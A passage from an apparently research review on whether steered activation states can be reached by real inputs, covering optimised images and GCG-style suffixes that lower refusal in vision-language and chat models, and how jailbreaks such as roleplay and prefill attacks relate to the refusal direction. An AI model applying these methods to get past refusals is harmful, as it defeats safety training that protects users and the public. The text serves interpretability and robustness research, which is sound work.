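Large image networks have the same limitation, and we can quantify it in the first layer of Inception-V1. Geirhos and colleagues report that this layer has 802,816 values before its non-linearity. It computes them from 150,528 pixel values using only weighted sums and fixed added terms, so all its reachable states lie in a flat subspace of at most 150,528 dimensions. A random edit of length L has a component of length about 0.43L within a subspace of that size and one of about 0.90L perpendicular to it. The edited state is therefore typically at least about 0.90L from any state an image could produce, even if pixels could take any value. This is stronger than the result that steering almost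 surely misses every prompt, because it gives a distance.

The same argument doesn't rule out states in later layers that have fewer values than the image has pixels. It also applies to random edits, whereas a direction computed from the network's responses to real images may lie mostly within the reachable subspace.

*Feature Visualization* describes images optimised to activate two neurons at once. Combining a neuron that responds to black-and-white images with one that responds to mosaics produces a black-and-white mosaic. Results like this show that some combinations are reachable, but a layer's state can involve hundreds of directions at once, and little is known about how they interact, according to the article.

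### Reconstructing and copying a state

Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), tried to recover an image from a whole vector of activations. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives their objective as

minimise loss(f(x), T) + λR(x),

where T is the target vector, and the loss measures how far f(x) is from it, for example by Euclidean distance. They tried two regularisers, one that penalises extreme pixel values and one that favours patches of uniform colour.

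When T comes from a real image, a preimage must exist, so the experiment tests whether a search can find one. There may be many preimages, because an image network with ReLUs need not be injective. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest sampling many reconstructions to learn which differences between images the representation ignores.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict the original image from the activations. It recovered colours and rough outlines from higher layers, and even from the class probabilities. This shows how much information the activations retain, but a reconstruction that resembles the original isn't necessarily a preimage. The second network learns to predict an average of the images that could have produced the activations, and that average may produce a different state in the first network.

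Sabour and colleagues asked whether a small change to one image could give it another image's internal state. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes it, their method takes a source image s and a target image t from a different class, and solves

minimise the distance between f(x) and f(t), subject to |x_i − s_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The bound ε keeps x looking like the source. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the altered activations, the results resembled the target. An image can therefore look like one thing to a person but produce activations that encode something else.

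The target state is reachable because the target image produces it. The new finding is that an image very close to the source can produce a similar state. A filter that accepts only images close to a known harmless picture therefore doesn't necessarily keep the network's internal state close to the one that picture produces.

Images altered to change a classifier's answer often show a similar shift. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured activations in the last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same detectors at every position). Many altered images had activations far from those of real images in their original class, and the great majority had activations closer to those of the class the classifier wrongly assigned.

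*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) drops the requirement for a target image and lets the searcher specify any activation vector. The search can reduce the distance to this vector, but reaching zero may be impossible.

### Images sent to language models

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns an image into vectors, and a projector converts these into visual tokens that the language model processes alongside the embedded text. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B converts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 visual tokens. Unlike a text token, a visual token doesn't have to match an entry in the embedding table, so it can vary almost continuously.

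Images therefore give users something close to a soft prompt, but an image can supply only vectors that its encoder and projector can generate. Jiang and Haghtalab's surjectivity theorem therefore doesn't extend to images.

Even an unoptimised image can shift a model's activations. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) paired harmful text requests with a blank image and compared the activations with those for the text alone. Part of the shift pointed towards the activations of safe requests. Across several sets of requests with images, the sets whose shifts matched this direction more closely had higher rates of harmful compliance. This is a correlation, but it fits with *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025), which measures an image's effect by how far it moves the activations along the refusal direction.

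*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that images unrelated to a request changed how readily models refused it, even when the prompt told them to ignore the image. The study examined only the models' inputs and outputs, so it can't confirm that the same internal shift was responsible.

In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) optimised images to imitate activation steering. They added a steering vector to the model's activations for a neutral image, then searched for an image that produced activations close to the result without the vector. A single image had to work across many prompts. Their refusal score is the percentage of probability that the model gives to a refusing answer when compared with a complying one.

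| Model and aim | No steering | System prompt | Steering vector | Optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, refuse less | 64.3 | 69.8 | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, refuse more | 64.3 | 82.4 | 93.4 | 83.1 |
| IDEFICS2, refuse less | 52.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| IDEFICS2, refuse more | 52.0 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 94.0 |

The images had about as large an effect as the steering vectors, and changed scores on a general knowledge test by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Images could therefore produce the steered behaviour in these two models, at least when it is measured by a choice between two prepared answers. The table does not establish that the images reproduced the steered activation states. On IDEFICS2, they changed refusal more than the vectors they were meant to imitate, so they must have done something else as well.

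*VISOR++* (Balakrishnan and Phute, 2025) describes the search in more detail. For refusal, the search used one token position in four or five layers, far less than the whole state of a layer, and allowed any pixel values. Balakrishnan and Phute also made a single image that lowered the scores of both models, to 35.3 and 29.0. On seven models not used in the search, this image reduced refusal by at most 4.8 points and had no effect on one of them.

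The pixel changes can also be small. In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) changed each pixel of a photograph by no more than a fixed amount to stop vision-language models from revealing personal attributes such as age and race. They computed one steering vector for leaving such details out of descriptions and another for refusing direct questions about them, then optimised each photograph to shift the activations along both vectors. On LLaVA-1.5, the altered photographs raised refusals of direct questions from 2.8% to 72.7%, while adding steering vectors directly to the activations raised them to 70.3%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the photographs raised refusals from 9.0% to 56.7%, while steering raised them to 78.5%. Accuracy on unrelated questions about the photographs fell by about 4 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 11 on Qwen2.5-VL.

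Xing and colleagues reward a shift for pointing the same way as the steering vector, which is less demanding than matching a steered state. If a shift has length 10 and its cosine with the vector is 0.8, it moves the activation 8 units along the vector and 6 units at right angles to it. They penalise the sideways part because it can interfere with the other steering direction. The altered photographs also reduced disclosure on seven models not used in the search, by 2.3 to 36.6 percentage points more than random noise of the same size. That transfer is stronger than *VISOR++* found, although the two studies measured different behaviours on different models.

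## Prompts optimised to produce chosen activations

A prompt search can't make the small adjustments that work on pixels, because replacing a token replaces its embedding with another row of the embedding table, often a distant one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about two million neighbours that differ from it in one token, so testing even these takes a lot of computation.

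### How GCG searches over tokens

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to attack chat models, uses gradients to decide which replacements are worth trying. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, explain how a gradient is possible at all. Software normally looks up a token's embedding by its number, and a lookup has no gradient. But multiplying the table by a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place gives the same embedding, and multiplication does have a gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss at the current embedding e_old, then swapping in a token with embedding e_new should change the loss by about

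g · (e_new − e_old).

The search then goes as follows:

1. Compute this estimate for every token at every position, and shortlist the most promising tokens for each position.
2. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from its shortlist.
3. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

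The third step is necessary because the estimate is reliable only for small moves. Suppose an embedding is a single number z, the loss is (z − 3)², and the current token is at z = 1, where the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. The estimated change in loss is −8 for a token at z = 3 and −20 for a token at z = 6. The token at z = 6 looks better, but switching to it raises the loss to 9, while switching to the token at z = 3 lowers it to 0.

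Changing one token at a time can also leave the search stuck. If two tokens lower the loss only when they appear together, swapping in just one of them doesn't help, so GCG may never make either swap.

Zou and colleagues used a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with a given phrase of agreement. The same search works with any loss that has a gradient, including one computed from activations.

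### Text that activates one feature

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted GCG to do for text what activation maximisation does for images. Their method looks for a prompt t that maximises

f(t) − λ × (the model's average surprise at the tokens of t),

where f(t) is the activation of a neuron or the size of the activation along a chosen direction. The second term favours fluent text. The method keeps several prompts with different values of λ, which range from readable text that activates the target moderately to gibberish that activates it strongly.

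Later work often targets the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Ideally, each direction, or latent, stands for one concept. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for methods that edit text to activate chosen latents while keeping the text fluent.

Cardoso and colleagues tried GCG on latents of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and found that success depended strongly on the starting prompt. Prompts optimised in parallel for the same latent often ended with very different losses. Their own method, ADAPT, first builds several starting prompts from tokens the model considers likely, then improves them in separate groups so that variants of one prompt don't crowd out the rest. It consistently beat GCG and two other methods. So when GCG fails to activate a latent, the starting prompt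 may be the cause, and some other text may activate the latent well.

A latent's activation is only one number, whereas reproducing a steered state means matching thousands of numbers at every position compared.

### Inverting steered states one token at a time

Mishra and colleagues tried this on three chat models with roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

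Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues designed to recover a prompt from its activations. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at the first position depends only on the first token. SipIt tries tokens there until one produces the given state, fixes that token, and moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes at most two million trials, while trying every prompt would take 10^100.

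SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. It failed at the first token when given steered activations, for every model and prompt, because no token produced a state close to the steered one.

A failed search at the first position is stronger evidence than most failed searches, because only as many states are reachable there as the vocabulary has tokens, and SipIt checks all of them. But the first position in a chat model usually holds a template token that the user can't change, so failure there is little evidence of what a user could do. SipIt also assumes that the prompt has the same length as the original. A longer prompt might still come close to the target states at the later positions, where the model begins its reply.

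Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt, sometimes with small changes, and the model answered it as it would without steering. They conclude that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can reproduce.

The geometry supports a weaker conclusion. Let w be the steering edit, and let d be the difference between another prompt's state and the original prompt's state. The other prompt is nearer to the steered state only if

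2(w · d) > ‖d‖².

If w has length 5 and d has length 4, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed 0.4. Most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular, so a one-token change would rarely meet this condition, and the original prompt would remain the nearest. Stronger steering lowers the required cosine, but the original prompt was still nearest or nearly nearest at high strengths. This is some evidence that no single-token change moves the activations far along the steering vector, but it isn't evidence about prompts that differ in many tokens.

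### Longer prompts and other searches

Mishra and colleagues tested longer prompts, with up to 64 demonstrations. They placed the steered reply after the test request and compared activations at the positions of both. The longer prompts moved a small Llama model's activations away from the steered state. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance from the steered state rose only slightly.

This distance counts every difference between two activation vectors, including differences unrelated to refusal. Any 64 examples would change the activations at later positions, and a prefix of 64 harmless exchanges would show how much of the increase comes from length alone. The test for successful attacks is also lenient, because it counts any reply that lacks common refusal phrases. In one sample, after 64 demonstrations, the model answered a request for a program to break into a secure network by describing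 a program to promote one, which a phrase check would count as a success.

In other preliminary searches, an automatic prompt optimiser called GEPA produced a prompt that told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply and quoted the start of the steered reply, but the model still refused. Soft prompts of up to 15 vectors didn't reproduce the steered replies either. In another test, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model copied out a steered reply word for word when asked. Its activations at those positions didn't match the steered ones, so the same text can come from quite different internal states.

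### Making a model answer in German

Akar set an easier target, matching activations in four layers and only at the few fixed tokens that chat templates put between the user's message and the model's reply. One example is an English question that the model would normally answer in English.

1. Compute a German vector for each of the four layers by subtracting average activations on English examples from average activations on German ones.
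2. Run the question through the model, add the vectors at the template positions, and record the resulting activations as the target.
3. Put 20 placeholder tokens after the question and let GCG replace them one at a time, so as to lower the squared distance to the target, added up over the template positions and the four layers.
4. Run the question with the finished suffix and no edit, and check whether the reply is in German.

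GCG tried 512 candidates at each of 250 steps, so it tested 128,000 of about 10^100 possible suffixes. On 30 questions, the suffixes produced German replies 86.7% of the time in Gemma-2-2B, 96.7% in two Qwen models and 100% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, the suffixes did almost as well as the edit they imitated, since adding the vectors directly at the same positions gave 90%.

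Matching activations also worked better in Gemma-2-2B than using GCG to target a German opening phrase, which succeeded 36.7% of the time. An earlier method, Steering-SSR, only targets a chosen angle between the activations and the steering vector. In Akar's tests, it succeeded 40% of the time using the last position alone and 53.3% using all the template positions.

The suffix also seems to act much like a steering vector at the positions it was meant to affect. Akar measured how each suffix changed the activations at the template positions, averaged these changes over the 30 questions, and added the average to the model's activations when no suffix was present. At twice its original strength, this vector produced German replies 80% of the time.

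Gradient descent on soft tokens came closer to the target than GCG did with real ones. At half the usual steering strength, soft suffixes raised the rate of German replies from 53.3% to 96.7% in Gemma-2-2B and from 80% to 93.3% in Qwen3-1.7B. Restricting the search to real tokens therefore gave worse results, but this could be because better real-token suffixes don't exist or because GCG didn't find them. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, none of the replies were in German.

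Matching the target activations more closely does not always produce better output. At full strength, soft suffixes in Qwen3-1.7B produced German only 70% of the time, compared with 96.7% for ordinary tokens, because many of the replies were empty. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong and pushed the activations to extreme values. GCG's less exact match may have reduced the effect of a bad target.

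Reachability depends on how close the activations come to the target, not on whether the model replies in German, which anyone can get by asking. Akar plots the remaining distance only as a fraction of its starting value, and the curves flatten after about 100 steps. Starting the search from a plain request for German instead of placeholders hardly changed the success rates. It would be more useful to know how close that request comes to the target before any optimisation. If it is already close, the German vector mostly reproduces what an ordinary instruction does.

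Akar used GCG to optimise a single suffix on 20 questions at once in Gemma-2-2B. The suffix worked on 73.3% of 30 new questions in that model, but on only 5% of the original questions in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Akar then repeated the search, but had GPT-5.5 rewrite the half-finished suffix as readable text before GCG continued. The new suffix worked on 96.7% of the new questions, and on all of them in the larger model. It ended about as far from the target as the first suffix had, so the improvement probably came from wording that both models could interpret, which the distance didn't measure.

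### The same method applied to refusal

For refusal, Akar reversed the vector to target a model less likely to refuse, and tested 22 harmful requests. One score counts replies that avoid a list of refusal phrases. The other comes from HarmBench, a classifier that judges whether the reply gives the harmful content. The table shows percentages for Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | German reply | No refusal phrase | Harmful reply (HarmBench) |
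|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors added at the template positions | 90.0 | 81.8 | 50.0 |
| Suffix optimised to match those activations | 86.7 | 90.9 | 27.3 |
| Suffix optimised for an opening phrase | 36.7 | 36.4 | 13.6 |
| Suffix optimised for an angle (Steering-SSR, template positions) | 53.3 | 100.0 | 22.7 |

Without steering or a suffix, between 4.5% and 13.6% of replies were harmful, depending on the model. The activation-matched suffixes therefore had an effect, but they produced harmful replies to only 6 of the 22 requests, compared with 11 for the vectors. Replies produced with the suffixes contained refusal phrases slightly less often than those produced with the vectors, so the suffixes reproduced the change in wording better than the change in substance. With 22 requests and one random seed, part of either difference could be chance.

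The vectors are also a weak target here, because adding them produced harmful replies only half the time, and a suffix that matched them perfectly should do no better. Akar added them only at the template positions, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every position and layer.

GCG had not converged either, since doubling the number of steps raised the rate of harmful replies from 27.3% to 31.8% in Gemma-2-2B and from 40.9% to 54.5% in Qwen3-1.7B. The 54.5% is higher than the 50% that GCG reached in Qwen3-1.7B after 250 steps when optimising for an opening phrase.

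The distance to the target fell by similar proportions for German and refusal, but only the German replies came close to the steered behaviour. Akar notes that a suffix can match the target closely and still fail to produce a harmful answer. Squared distance weights errors equally in all directions, but a small error in one direction may affect the answer more than a large error in another.

### Why the two experiments are compatible

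Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so text placed after a request can't change the activations at the request's positions. Mishra and colleagues steer those positions too, along with each token of the reply, so no suffix can meet their definition of success, however well it works. Akar compares only the template positions, whose activations the suffix can change because they come after it.

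Matching those few positions may be enough to change a whole reply. Zhu and Zhu steered only a short stretch of tokens, starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every generated token, sometimes with a stretch of just one token. The edited states influence the first words of the reply, and later tokens attend to both.

Matching more positions is harder. Zhu and Zhu also study how well one fixed edit can imitate the effect of added prompt tokens in an attention head as the state at the position attending to them changes. Adding more prompt or steered tokens can shrink the set of states for which the match is exact, and it generally made the match less accurate in their measurements. Akar saw something similar with text placed before the question, which can affect the question's positions. In Gemma-2-2B, prefixes optimised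 to match only the template positions produced German replies 60% of the time, but the rate fell to 33.3% when the target also included steering at the question's positions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having to match more positions, because the target also changes and may itself work less well.

The two experiments also differ in how close a match they require. SipIt looks for the one token that produces a given state, while Akar accepts any suffix that changes the reply, so the theorem about exact preimages doesn't contradict the German result. By the earlier counting argument, 20 tokens are far too few to come near most activation vectors, even at one position. The German vector is evidently atypical, probably because the model already uses it.

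### Prompts that exist but searches miss

Searches for prompts that produce chosen outputs give a rough idea of how far short prompts can push a model. Bhargava and colleagues could make the true next word of a Wikipedia passage the most likely one at least 97% of the time with ten tokens or fewer. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 words the model considered most likely, and 46% of the time in Falcon-7b when it was chosen at random from the model's whole ranking. Among the words they could reach, those the model had ranked as very unlikely didn't need noticeably longer prompts than the rest.

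A single next word is a much coarser target than an internal state. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so choosing the most likely token divides the space of final activations into at most 65,536 regions, and a prompt succeeds if its final activation falls anywhere in the right region. The search found no prompt for 54% of random words, and nobody knows how many of those words have one that works.

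Hu and colleagues studied a problem with a known solution. They prompted a model to love a particular animal and had it write thousands of number sequences. Training a second copy of the model on such numbers can give it the same preference, an effect called subliminal learning. They instead searched for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to produce the same numbers. No prompt can do better on average than the one that generated the data, so they could compare the result of each search with that prompt.

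On data from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's average loss was 0.523 with no system prompt and 0.410 with the true system prompt. GCG found prompts that lowered the loss to 0.470, nearly half the improvement the true prompt gave. All 20 prompts were gibberish, none named the animal, and they barely changed which animal the model said it preferred.

The paper's method, SALVE, optimises a soft prompt, asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the sentences that best explain the numbers. It lowered the loss to 0.437, about three quarters of the possible improvement, and 18 of its 20 prompts named the animal. A search over ordinary tokens can therefore fail even when a short, readable prompt exists and another search can nearly find it.

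SALVE was much less reliable when the preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of all these runs, it found wording that named the animal but rejected it for wording that fitted the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suggest that prompts are less expressive than changes to all of a model's weights, so a prompt can only be a "lossily compressed" version of what fine-tuning does. This fits the weaker match that Akar found for refusal. But nobody knows how good the best prompt is for a steered model, so the poorer result could again be due to the search failing to find it.

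### How to measure whether a failure is within reach

Suppose steering makes a model give a harmful answer, but no search has found a prompt that does the same. Whether this is reassuring depends on three quantities that researchers could measure on the same model.

One question is how close a prompt's activations must come to the steered state to produce the harmful answer. A researcher can start from the steered state, move it gradually towards the state produced by the best prompt, and note where the harmful answer disappears. The comparison should cover only positions that the user's text can affect, and a strict judge should score the answers. Dividing each distance by the length of the steering edit would make results comparable between studies, with 0 meaning an exact match and 1 meaning no closer than the original prompt.

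Another is how close the search came, on the same scale. Mishra and colleagues report distances in the units of each model's activations, and Akar reports squared distances relative to their starting value, so we can't yet compare their results.

The last is how close the search would have come if a suitable prompt existed. To find out, the researcher writes a prompt, records its activations, hides the prompt, and runs the search on those activations. The hidden prompt's state should be about as far from the search's starting point as the steered state is. Suppose the harmful answer disappears at a distance of 0.3 from the steered state, and the search gets no closer than 0.6. If the search usually gets within 0.1 of hidden prompts' states, then prompts of that length probably don't come close enough to this steered state. If it also stops at 0.6 on those states, its failure is no evidence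 that the steered state is out of reach.

SipIt passes this test for prompts of the same length as the original, since it recovers real prompts from their activations. Nobody has published such a test for suffixes that GCG optimises to match activations. The nearest equivalent is the search for the prompt behind the number sequences, where GCG failed to recover a prompt that certainly existed. Until someone runs the test on activations, we can't tell from the weaker results for refusal whether suitable prompts don't exist or are only hard to find.

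## Whether jailbreaks and refusal ablation use the same mechanism

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chat model answer a request it would normally refuse. Ablating the refusal direction has a similar effect. If jailbreaks weaken the same internal signal that ablation removes, the ablated model is a fair guide to what prompts can make the original model do. Otherwise, developers have to test for the two weaknesses separately.

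"The same mechanism" could mean three things. The projection r · h measures the strength of the refusal signal, where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins.

- The projection falls: r · h is lower with the jailbreak than without it.
- The fall causes compliance: the model would have refused if r · h had stayed at its usual value.
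- The states match: the jailbreak moves h close to the ablated state, h − (r · h) r.

A jailbreak can lower the projection onto the refusal direction without that drop being the reason it works. Even when the drop is the reason, the resulting activations may be unlike those that ablation produces. The drop, its causal role, and the similarity to ablation therefore each need a separate test.

### The refusal direction since 2024

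Arditi and colleagues also examined how one adversarial suffix, a type of jailbreak, affected the refusal direction in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The suffix lowered the projection on that direction, and the attention heads that normally contribute to it attended less to the request and more to the suffix. A prompt could therefore have an effect similar to ablation, but one suffix on one small model is little evidence about jailbreaks in general.

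Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts a refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and tests the direction by adding and removing it. The paper compares prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, whereas Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones.

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that activations at the last token of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the template tokens that follow cluster by whether the model refuses. Deleting those template tokens lowered refusal of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9% in an 8-billion-parameter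 Llama 3 model. Steering with the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction also had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them. A jailbreak could therefore prevent refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

A model can also have many refusal directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for a direction with three properties: adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it barely changes answers to harmless ones. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

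λ1 b1 + λ2 b2 + … + λn bn, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are perpendicular to each other. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for refusal directions that work independently. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because ablating one can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. They therefore required that ablating either direction leave the other unaffected across layers, and found several directions that met this requirement and controlled refusal.

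A jailbreak could therefore lower the projection on one refusal direction and leave others unchanged. But this search selects directions by their effect on the output, as did the search that found Makelov and colleagues' misleading patching direction. It can show which edits control refusal, but not which directions jailbreak prompts change.

### Whether the projection falls

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, directly measured how jailbreaks change a model's activations. They tested 400 harmful requests on three chat models, using four kinds of attack: GCG suffixes, rewriting by another language model, a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. For each kind, they averaged the difference between the activations with and without the attack, over the requests where it succeeded. In all but the earliest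 layers, this average change pointed partly away from refusal, much more than it pointed along a random direction.

Yu and colleagues included only successful attacks in this average, so it doesn't tell us whether failed attacks lower the projection too. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, made that comparison for prompts that surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions. They wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request and subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. If R is this difference for plain requests and D the difference inside the roleplay, the fraction of the original contrast that survives is

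(D · R) / (R · R).

For example, if R is (4, 0) and D is (1, 2), the fraction is 4/16, or 0.25.

When roleplay overcame a refusal, 75% to 80% of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests survived at the request's tokens in the late layers of three models, but only 9% to 14% survived at the template tokens just before the reply. This fits the finding that models encode harm and refusal at different positions. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction has less influence where the reply begins.

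Even when the model refused despite the roleplay, only 0.26 to 0.30 of the contrast's strength remained just before the reply. Most of the fall seems to come from the added text, whether or not the attack works, so comparing plain requests with successful jailbreaks exaggerates how much of the fall is related to success. In the Llama and Qwen models, the roleplay prompts also lacked a system message that the plain prompts had, but Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case.

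The size of the fall also poorly predicts how often a type of jailbreak works. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, computed a harmfulness direction in four chat models and measured how closely activations at the end of the instruction aligned with it. Most effective jailbreaks reduced the alignment, though much less in MPT-7B than in the other models. In Qwen1.5-14B, one type succeeded on 97% of requests with a fairly small reduction. Another succeeded on only 30%, although it was one of the two types that usually caused the largest reductions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise finds that jailbreaks affect harm-related latents differently in the two models it studies.

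A prefill attack supplies the first words of the model's reply. Because these words come after the prompt, they can't change the prompt's activations, so the attack can't lower the projection at the end of the prompt. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that prefilling reduced refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%.

Kwon also measured the projection onto a harm direction at the start of the reply, where it mostly reflected which words were there. The projection was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, but a harmless opening unrelated to the request gave an even lower value, −0.82. A fall in the projection is therefore weak evidence that a jailbreak suppressed a harm signal, unless harmless text of a similar kind leaves the projection higher.

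### Restoring the direction during a jailbreak

A researcher can test whether the fall causes compliance by restoring the projection while the model processes a jailbreak. The result depends on whether the edit adds a fixed amount or resets the projection to its usual value. For example, an imaginary model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds its pressure to comply. For a plain harmful request, the signal is 6 and the pressure is 2.

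| Prompt | Signal | Pressure | Reply | After adding 5 to the signal | After resetting the signal to its usual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that lowers the signal | 1 | 2 | complies | refuses | refuses |
| Jailbreak that raises the pressure | 6 | 8 | complies | refuses | complies |
| Harmless request | 0 | 2 | answers | refuses | answers |

Adding 5 to the signal makes the model refuse everything, so this test can't distinguish the two jailbreaks. Resetting the signal distinguishes them because it stops only the jailbreak that depends on lowering the signal.

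Yu and colleagues used a reset. With m for the average projection of the original harmful requests, they changed the activations during successful attacks to

h′ = h − (r · h) r + m r.

This reset sharply reduced the success of all four kinds of attack without making the models' text worse, which is good evidence that these attacks depend on lowering the refusal signal. However, the reset uses an average. If the average were 6, a request whose projection was 4 before the attack would be reset to 6, so some refusals may come from making the signal stronger than it was originally. Resetting each request to its own value from before the attack would remove this doubt.

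Ball and colleagues' main experiment is closer to adding a fixed amount. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the average activation without the jailbreak from the average with it. They then subtracted this jailbreak vector from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same type and of other types. Most of the vectors reduced the success rate from 100% to below 5%, and the least effective reduced it to 14%. Random vectors of the same length reduced it to between 57% and 71%. Even the vector computed from GCG suffixes, which are gibberish and differ from one request to the next, reduced it to zero in the three models where they tested it.

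Ball and colleagues also added the vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests in Vicuna-13B. Between 34% and 83% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3% for a random vector. They reasonably conclude that the jailbreaks share a component, but it doesn't follow that every jailbreak depends on it. If all the vectors point partly away from refusal, subtracting any of them adds some of the refusal direction, which could also defeat a jailbreak that works by raising the pressure to comply.

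Harmless requests are therefore an important control. Some of the edits Chowdhury and colleagues tried restored refusal in every case, but they had computed those edits from the same requests they tested. In later tests on separate requests, an edit that reversed the average effect of the scenario text brought back refusal without restoring the model's ability to tell which requests to refuse. It raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

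Random vectors are another control, and testing only one isn't enough. When Kwon added the harm direction at the positions of the reply during the prefill attack, the refusal rate rose to 48%. With 24 random vectors of the same length, the rate averaged 14% but ranged from 0 to 60% depending on the vector. Kwon also replaced the whole activation at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful prompts, and the refusal rate rose to 100%. An average from harmless prompts had the same effect, so the replacement probably worked by disrupting the forced continuation, after which the model refused by default.

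Kwon had more success with a vector computed by subtracting the average activations of replies with the attack from those of replies without it. Adding this vector early in the reply raised refusal of new requests from about zero to 74%, while a random vector had no effect. Refusal of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. But the activations without the attack came from replies in which the model was already refusing. Adding the vector can restart a refusal, but this doesn't establish that the attack worked by removing that vector.

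Another of Kwon's experiments suggests that the prefill attack mostly doesn't work by suppressing refusal. Preventing the early part of the reply from attending to the forced words raised refusal from 3% to 24%. In a version of the model without safety training, the same change lowered the rate of harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. That version has no trained refusal to suppress, so the forced words must influence it in some other way. The simplest explanation is that language models tend to continue text in the way it began. Ablation also makes the model comply, but by removing a signal that this attack can leave intact.

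An edit's effect also depends on its size and position. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studies prompts that question a statement and may then reaffirm it. Questioning lowered the refusal signal in 99 of 105 samples, and reaffirming the statement recovered 63% of the loss. In 13 selected cases, an edit along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11 of the prompts with reaffirmation but in none of those with questioning alone, where the signal started lower. Pushing further along the direction restored refusal in 11 of the questioning-only prompts, compared with 1 for a random direction. Testing only the smaller edit on these prompts would have wrongly suggested that the direction had no effect.

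*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) finds a similar dependence on position. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, copying activations from the point where refusal first appears restored refusal in more than 60% of cases in the best setting, while copying them from the final token restored it in about 30%. Copying from more tokens or layers at once raised the rate.

Even when an edit breaks refusal, the reverse edit may not restore it. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports that releasing a withheld answer takes a more local edit than restoring a refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues instead found a larger effect when restoring refusal. Giving three attention heads in Llama the outputs they would have had without the scenario text reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, but the opposite swap raised it by only 20.5. A component can therefore seem important when tested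 in one direction and minor when tested in the other.

### Comparing the whole states

Even if a jailbreak depends on lowering the refusal signal, the activation state it produces may otherwise be very different from the one ablation produces. Ablation changes the activation only along r, whereas a jailbreak adds text, which also changes what the model represents about the topic, style and task.

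Ball and colleagues found that the cosine between the vectors for different types of jailbreak was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. At a cosine of 0.5, using one vector to predict another of equal length gives as large an error as predicting no change. The types also formed separate clusters in activation space. The vectors may share a component that weakens refusal, but each also has a large component of its own, which ablation along a single direction can't reproduce.

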